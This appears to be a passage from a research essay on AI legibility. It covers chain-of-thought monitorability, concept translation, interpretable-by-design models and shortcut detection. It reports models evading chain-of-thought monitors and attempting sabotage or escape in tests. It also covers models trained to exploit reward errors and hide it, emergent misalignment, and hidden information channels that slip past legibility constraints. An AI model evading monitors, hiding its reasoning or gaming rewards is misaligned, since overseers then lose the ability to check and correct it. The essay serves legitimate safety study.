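If better pretraining makes reasoning less visible, opacity would have grown even if OpenAI had never looped a layer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a later essay by Pachocki, gives figures that help to test this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is

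$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce important new mathematics about 0.76. These correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37%, 40% and 47%. The differences look small, but they compound. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 20 tokens about 20 times as probable.

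In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the flat period, OpenAI's models improved mostly through reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning, which gave overseers more to read. In 2026 the base models improved, and they began to do more without writing out their reasoning. If this is right, people came to rely on the chain of thought in years that were unusually favourable to it.

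This result calls for caution because the test set is OpenAI's own code, the models didn't all divide text into tokens the same way, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Pretraining and architecture are also hard to separate, because developers change the architecture partly to lower perplexity. If loops helped Astra predict text better, some of the effect that OpenAI attributes to pretraining is due to the loops. A fair comparison would need a looped model and an unlooped model with the same perplexity.

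Still, Astra would probably have been harder to monitor than Sol even without looping. Pachocki expects the trend to continue. He predicts that at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, new capabilities will appear and the main methods for auditing models will degrade further. The next release is consistent with this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some of OpenAI's tests, although monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

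### Cost, customers and rivals

It isn't clear whether OpenAI wanted a cheaper model or a better one. Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power per prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about prices. That account of the mechanism is doubtful, since looping saves memory for the weights rather than computation. Raschka explains that looping doesn't shrink the cache of results from earlier tokens either. Nanbeige's developers halved the cache by sharing it between the two passes, but they dropped the idea because the model got worse.

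Looping could still lower the cost of an answer if the model then wrote less. If loops add 20% to the computation per token but the model needs 40% fewer tokens, the total computation falls to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 of what it was, a saving of 28%. The company would save money only because the model wrote out less of its reasoning, which would also leave people less of it to read.

Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the risk for commercial advantage while aiming for a trillion-dollar stock-market listing. The motive is plausible, but she infers it from the company's situation and doesn't describe how OpenAI made the decision. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data explain most of Astra's quality. He found that it was among the leading models on an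 independent index of coding ability, but not far ahead of the others.

Customers could see Astra's abilities and price, but they couldn't directly notice the loops, because a looped model's output looks like any other model's. They could read in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor, but the public objections came mainly from safety researchers and commentators. This fits the idea that opacity can spread because buyers don't select against it, though a few months of one product's sales can't establish that.

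It is harder to tell whether other laboratories have followed. Nanbeige4.2-3B was available before Astra, and the basic idea of looping dates to a 2018 paper, so a rival wouldn't have needed OpenAI's example. The largest American developers keep their architectures secret. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could publish, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning text is and how much it helps a monitor. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. If one of them gave up some legibility for a better model, outsiders might learn of it only from another leak.

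The case is therefore weak evidence that opaque products drive out legible ones, because nobody has shown that Astra won customers because of its loops or that a rival copied them. It is better evidence for a change in which each new model is a little less legible than the one it replaces. The simple model of the opaque share left out this change, which can happen without a more legible competitor losing sales. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was in some respects harder to monitor than Astra.

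## Whether learned concepts are foreign to people and can be translated

A model can be hard to read even if every concept inside it is familiar. GPT-6 Astra may use the same ideas a person would to work through a problem in its layers, but write down less of its reasoning. Better interpretability tools could then recover the unwritten part. The concern about competition is much more serious if capable systems win by using concepts foreign to people and people can't learn those concepts even after researchers find them.

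### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason for optimism. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but someone across the room needs only its temperature, its pressure and a few other quantities to predict its effects, because noise wipes out the details of individual molecules over that distance. Wentworth proposes that most systems have short summaries like this, that people's everyday concepts largely are such summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will find the same ones because they come from the world rather than from the learner. If so, a network that only learned to predict well should still learn a concept of "tree" that people recognise.

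This argument is most convincing for physical objects that everyone has to deal with. A summary is useful only to a learner that needs the information it summarises, and a network may benefit from details that people ignore. The loan model processes millions of bank statements, so it can improve by distinguishing patterns of income that no underwriter had to tell apart.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the idea that networks' representations become more similar as the networks scale, even between images and text, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues argued that fewer representations work for a model with many tasks, that a larger model is more likely to find the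 best of them, and that training favours simple solutions.

To test this, researchers might take 1,000 captioned photographs and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item $i$, they list the $k$ items whose vectors are nearest to it in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and compute the average overlap:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

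If $k$ is 10 and the two lists for a photograph of a harbour share three items, that photograph contributes 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01. In the 2024 paper, the scores rose with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and the maximum of 1 was noise or a real difference.

Larger models can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to meaning. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. With 30 layers in one and 40 in the other, that is the best of 1,200 comparisons, which will be higher than a typical one even if the models have nothing in common. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues shuffled which item went with which, measured how high the scores got by chance, and corrected for it. The upward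 trend in measures of overall geometry then largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Models increasingly agreed on which items belong near each other, though not on how far apart they are.

Researchers dispute the correction too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best score over all layers, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models, because some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations.

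Most tests of convergence compare models with each other and not with people, so finding that models converge would not show that people can read their concepts. Two loan models could agree perfectly about which applicants are alike but group them by a pattern that no lender has a name for. Convergence would still make translation easier, since an analyst who worked out the pattern in one model could look for it in the next.

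### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) describes how Olah, an interpretability researcher, expected the legibility of models' concepts to change with capability. On the curve Olah liked to draw, legibility starts high with simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to read. It falls for somewhat larger networks, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as networks improve and their concepts become clearer. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He thought this trend would continue until about human level, after which models would move to concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien".

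On this view, competition would at first favour concepts that people can read and later select against them. The change would come at different times in different fields. Chess programs, for example, passed the best humans in the 1990s.

The curve is a conjecture, and Hubinger stresses that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. A comparison of two image classifiers supports at most the rising part, and superposition could also explain why some neurons look confused. Hubinger also suspects that the final fall reflects only the limits of an unaided human reader. He thinks legibility might keep rising or level off if AI systems helped the overseer. Their help would be useful only if people could check the AI's translations.

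### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for foreign concepts because AlphaZero plays far better than people and learned without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, and that many of them became predictable at around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. This is good evidence that AI systems and people converge on similar concepts, at least where the rules are fixed.

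Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for what was left over. They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so that anything they found would be something AlphaZero had learned late. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rejected. If $z_t^{+}$ is the network's internal vector after move $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ the corresponding vector for a rejected one, they looked for a direction $v$ such that

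$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every move, and favoured directions with few non-zero entries. Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. (For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.)

Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they kept a concept only if they could find an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the early version on some of those positions and kept the concept only if this improved its play on the others more than training on random positions did.

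The researchers then tested the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games through its network, and the activations in one late layer spanned 8,269 independent directions. The same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. A concept passed only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games, no matter how many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

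The students were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then tried new ones on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved; one went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

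In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. That pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

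The study is small, and no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions as a control, although the researchers used that control for the AI students. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The scores may also understate learning, since grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. Because the concepts had already passed a test of teachability, the result of eight out of 13 can't be generalized to everything AlphaZero has learned.

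The grandmasters also acquired something closer to a skill than a translation. Schut and colleagues had no written description of the concepts, and they concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player who finds the right move half the time has learned something, but couldn't use it to audit AlphaZero. In the loan example, the loan officer would get better at guessing whom feature 4127 picks out, but a court would still have no explanation of the feature.

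Explanations in words are improving, though from a low base. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) judges an explanation of a chess move by how well its idea generalises to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly and often just described the board. A method that looks for properties present after the engine's move but absent after the alternative nearly tripled the models' average score. Go players have learned a good deal without formal explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that they improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies.

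So foreign concepts probably exist, and people can learn some of them with considerable effort. AlphaZero is an extreme case, however. Language models are first trained on human writing, which strongly favors human concepts, though more reinforcement learning may weaken this effect.

### Translating a finished model

Reading a model after training does not make it less capable, because the training is unchanged. It does take research time, and the translation may be inaccurate.

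Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two further copies of a language model as translators. One receives an internal vector from the model under study and describes it in a few paragraphs. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow the second to rebuild the vector accurately. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

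$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average vector. A description that conveyed nothing would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The finished translators for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An experiment with a poem shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its internal state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector. About half the time, the model then completed the couplet with a line that fitted the mouse. The same tool helped Anthropic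 trace a fault in an early version of the model.

A description can score highly and still be false. The translators' descriptions often contained false claims about the model's input text, and further training didn't make these less frequent. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

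Foreign concepts are especially hard for this method. Both copies were first trained on ordinary summaries of text, and they can communicate only in words. If the model had a concept without a name, the first copy might describe it as an odd mixture of familiar ideas, and the second might learn which vector that mixture stood for. The score would then be good even though the description misled the reader. The researchers checked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. But the 20% to 40% of variance that the descriptions miss could be noise, or it could include concepts that English has no short way to express.

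Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* approaches the problem from the model's vocabulary. Their tool, which found "halfway" while Claude was counting to five, gives each token $i$ a direction $v_i$ that makes that token more likely. The J-space consists of all the vectors that a few of these directions can add up to:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

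The limit $k$ on the number of directions is essential. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit the directions could combine to produce practically any vector. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary.

This tool's accuracy is harder to state in one number because it doesn't produce a score like the FVE. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next token. In the layers between, it can return a protein's biological function when the model has seen only the raw sequence. That gives an overseer a readable word for the model's conclusion but doesn't explain which patterns in the sequence led to it.

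Still, the J-space is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Anthropic reports that patterns in the J-space affect the model's reasoning even though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. If multi-step reasoning relies on representations that the model could put into words, people may be able to follow it without reading all of the model's other representations. But *Verbalizable Representations* tests only models that learned from human text, so this may not hold for systems trained mainly on their own experience.

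People can invent new words for concepts that existing words don't describe. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes this as a general approach to interpretability and describes AlphaZero's concepts as alien but learnable.

### Models built to be read

A developer can instead constrain a model so that people can read it from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that this often does not reduce accuracy. Her best evidence comes from tables of data in which each column already means something to people, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. She says complicated models often predict no better than simple ones on such data once someone has prepared the columns well.

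One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use and that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Her explanation is that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

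The bank's vendor might therefore need only a scorecard, with a line added for what feature 4127 picks out. Rudin admits that building such models takes more computation and expert labour, which can be a disadvantage even when they are just as accurate. Her argument is also weaker for text, sound and images, because a person or a network must first find meaningful variables in the tokens, sound waves or pixels. She and her colleagues built an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with parts of birds it saw in training, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so two patches it treats as alike may not look alike to a person.

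Language models built to be legible have varied enormously in how much performance they lose. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced a standard step in the transformer with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which encourages each neuron to have one meaning. The share of neurons for which people could quickly find a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to about 60% in most of the models. With an additional normalisation step, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones.

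OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, impose a much stricter constraint. Training sets nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, researchers could then isolate the circuit the model used and read it in full. To close a quotation in computer code, for example, one model detected the opening quotation mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the point where the quotation ended. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. But OpenAI had not found a way to make the sparse models much larger while keeping them readable. They also needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which would make a general-purpose model too expensive for any company to sell.

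In February 2026 the American start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that is a compromise between human concepts and learned ones. It passes most of its information through a layer of about 33,000 concepts that people have labelled and about 100,000 that the model found during training. The company claimed that the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models, but it has a commercial interest in that estimate, and a 10% loss could matter much more to some customers than to others. People would also still have to translate the concepts that the model found.

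### Where a constraint sends the computation

These performance losses are hard to compare because some constraints are easier to get around than others. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, so making one part of a network readable can move some of the computation to another part.

The clearest example is SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, a positive fraction that is larger for larger values. The fractions add up to 1. If four neurons have the values (4, 1, 1, 1), they become about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), so a concept concentrated in one neuron keeps most of its strength. If they have the values (2, 2, 2, 2), each falls to 0.5, so spreading a concept across neurons seems disadvantageous.

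But the normalisation step that restored performance can undo this. Suppose a concept is spread across the four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU reduces it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Normalisation then subtracts the average and rescales to a standard size, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again. Someone looking only at the neurons before normalisation would see two weak signals and might ignore them, while the next layer received the whole pattern. Anthropic's researchers suspected that many important features had survived this way and become harder to find than in an ordinary model. The rise from 35% to 60% may therefore overstate how much more of the model people could understand.

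Concepts with human labels can leak too. Suppose the loan model has to report "irregular income" as a number between 0 and 1, and its later steps use only the reported numbers. It could learn to report 0.62 for one kind of applicant and 0.63 for another, using the second decimal place to pass on information unrelated to income. Guide Labs' model has a more direct route around its concepts, a residual path for whatever they don't capture. The company says more than 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions comes through the concepts, which leaves up to 16% elsewhere. In the loan model, 16% of the score could easily determine whether an applicant gets the loan.

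Rewarding a model for looking legible creates a similar problem. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah saw promise in using interpretability tools to give a model feedback during training, the way teachers ask students to show their work. He and his co-authors also warned that the model might learn to look right in the tool while doing something else.

Weight-sparse transformers leave less room for hidden computation because the constraint applies to nearly every connection, which may be part of why they cost so much. Developers can at least measure how much a cheaper design relies on hidden computation by rounding the reported concept values to one decimal place, or blocking the residual path, and checking how much accuracy the model loses. If Steerling-8B kept its 90% with the residual path blocked, that performance would come from the concepts. If it fell to 60%, much of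 its ability would depend on a part of the model that has no labels.

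## Faults found by looking inside models

A developer who gives up speed or capability to keep a system legible may recover some of the loss by finding faults earlier. Many known faults are shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not when people use the system. Suppose most of the defaults in a bank's old records came from one branch that has since closed. A model trained on those records to predict defaults could score well by recognising that branch's forms. Testing it on more of the old records wouldn't reveal this, because the cue works there too.

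Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to solve sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst explained the trick in 1911. Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was relying on cues from the questioner's posture. Pfungst discovered this by changing the test, without studying the horse's brain. If better tests would also have exposed the faults researchers found by looking inside AI models, those faults are weaker evidence that the benefits of legibility outweigh its drawbacks.

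### Horses and copyright tags

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of a picture with statistics. Both recognised horses accurately.

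The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. It starts at the output and works backwards, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. If $R_p$ is the share of pixel $p$ and $f(x)$ is the score for picture $x$, then

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

For example, if a picture scores 10 for "horse" and the pixels in one corner account for 7 of that, it is worth checking what is in the corner. When the Fisher-vector classifier was examined, it was a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from car to horse. The neural network's answers hardly changed when the researchers removed the tag.

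Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. The test pictures came from the same website as the training pictures and had the same tags, so ordinary testing couldn't reveal the problem, though photographs from another source probably would have. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that an explanation can reveal a fault like this from a single picture. The experiment measured the fault but didn't test a repair, though a developer could crop the tags out of the training pictures or use the neural network instead.

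The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. People had missed the shortcut when they looked through heatmaps (pictures that show how much each pixel contributed to the classification) for all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only after using software to group the heatmaps by similarity.

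### X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published AI systems that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

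When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from a region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The new data was enough to show that something was wrong, and heatmaps suggested that the networks were relying on the markers that show the left and right sides of the body, on arrows and other annotations, and on how patients were positioned. To check this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

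Looking inside the networks also revealed faults that testing them on images from new hospitals could not. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network could use position to do well on the Spanish images without detecting any disease. Networks could also tell a patient's sex in both collections, which would help wherever infection rates differed between men and women. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

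Training networks on the Spanish images, where both classes came from one region, didn't fix the problem, because those networks also did badly elsewhere. Simpler models did no better, so a developer couldn't have avoided the problem by using one instead of a deep network.

Developers can detect some of these shortcuts without reading the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can tell positive from negative images better than chance, a diagnostic model trained on the same images could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

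These faults had commercial consequences. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and that shortcuts were a major reason. A company that had found its model's shortcuts early could have avoided spending money on a product that hospitals couldn't use.

### Inherited shortcuts

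Many companies build products on a general model that someone else trained, and those products can inherit the model's shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall, but among the images from papers and websites, it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 25 patients without COVID-19 (40%). The researchers extended relevance propagation to show why the model represents two images as similar. For two patients with COVID-19, the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays.

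The researchers tested a repair on CLIP, the general image model on which PubMedCLIP is based. A truck classifier built on CLIP was 85.0% accurate, but only 80.5% when they added a logo to every picture. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. After this repair, accuracy was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo, so the repair did not reduce accuracy on this task.

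The same study tested a detector for manufacturing defects. It gives a high score to a picture $x$ that is far from all the stored pictures $u_j$ of good products:

$$s(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2,$$

where softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. Relevance propagation showed that part of the detector's score came from very fine detail that had nothing to do with defects. Kauffmann and colleagues then simulated a factory that switched to a better way of shrinking its pictures, which smoothed away this detail. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had improved. Blurring the pictures first brought the F1 score back from 0.80 to 0.93, and to 0.94 on the original pictures.

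Trying several methods of shrinking pictures would have exposed this fault, but somebody had to think of doing that, and testing more pictures from the old software would not have helped. The detector is unusual because its formula fits on one line and anyone can read it. Reading the formula still wasn't enough to find the fault, because the fault depended on what the pictures contained.

### Removing gender from a classifier

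Researchers have removed a shortcut in a language model by editing internal features that people had interpreted. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using the numbers a small language model computes while processing their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly.

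The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier. They read text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, in a further version, also retrained the classifier on the original data. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

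| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair removed almost all of the model's dependence on gender. The researchers had to use directions rather than individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Testing on more male professors and female nurses would have missed the fault, which a test on male nurses would have revealed at once.

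The last row of the table shows that the commercial advantage is limited. A developer who has balanced data can get the same result by training on it, without reading any features. Reading the features is useful when such data don't exist or nobody has thought to collect them. It also requires sparse autoencoders for the model, which are expensive to train but only need to be trained once. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that more specialised autoencoders raised accuracy for the worst group by a further 12.5%. But the researchers used the balanced data to choose which features to remove, so the experiment doesn't show that people could have chosen them by reading.

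### A toxic persona

OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to study a fault they had deliberately caused in a commercial model, GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice in a narrow field. The copies then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. One trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Other researchers had already found this effect, called emergent misalignment, by asking models ordinary questions.

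To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal features before and after the extra training. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most and changed each one to see what it did. Ten strongly affected the bad behaviour. The most important, which the researchers called the toxic persona, was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and weakening it made the faulty copies behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

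The repair took little data and didn't depend on looking inside the model. Training a faulty copy on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%.

The toxic persona feature was more useful as an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already much more active than before, but the model still showed no misalignment on the behavioural test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment but had become more deceptive on other tests.

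A developer monitoring this feature might have cleaned up the training data sooner. But the researchers already knew what kind of fault to look for, and the training that caused it was short and narrow. They acknowledge that this made the audit relatively straightforward. It isn't clear how many false alarms a developer would get from monitoring thousands of features during normal training.

### Audits for hidden faults

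In 2025, a team at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, had to find it. Amodei reports that several succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. The exercise is good evidence that auditors need more than the ability to chat with a model, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from reading the model and how much from reading its data. The fault was also deliberate, so the exercise can't show how often normal training produces similar faults.

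The results of a larger experiment favoured ordinary questioning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with different tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% of the time when a helper model also generated many varied texts for the target model to continue.

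Tools that used the models' internals did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. Part of the reason is that the investigator, a fairly small model, often failed to use evidence the tools had given it. A better investigator might get more from the tools, but it would probably also ask better questions.

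Evidence from commercial products is thin. The fault that Anthropic traced with its translators is a single success and doesn't show how often they help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use by looking for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code because it relied on the names of a function's parameters instead of the arithmetic. It stated the wrong range for the function in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

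They found this by editing the prompt, at a cost of about $1 to $2 per investigation. They then tested whether three tools that read a model's internals would help an AI predict the effects of such edits, and none did. The tools' output usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but the translators' output identified the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Members of the team had helped to build two of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The test may still undervalue the tools, because it was about whether a proposed cause was right, and a tool can also be useful for suggesting a cause that nobody had thought of.

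### Maps that look right

Inspection can also mislead a developer. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For the model

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

the sensitivity to each input is just its weight, so a map based on sensitivity would show $(w_1, w_2)$. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the map should change. If the map stays much the same, it can't reveal what the model has learned.

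Some popular methods failed this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that this can happen when a map just traces the edges of objects, which looks sensible to a person even if the edges had nothing to do with the decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a second check, which compares the maps of a normal model with those of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. A developer who trusted a map that failed these checks might spend weeks repairing something that wasn't broken, or release a faulty model because the map seemed to highlight the right object.

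The studies of horses and X-rays are more convincing because the researchers used the maps to decide what to cut out or swap, and then measured whether the prediction changed.

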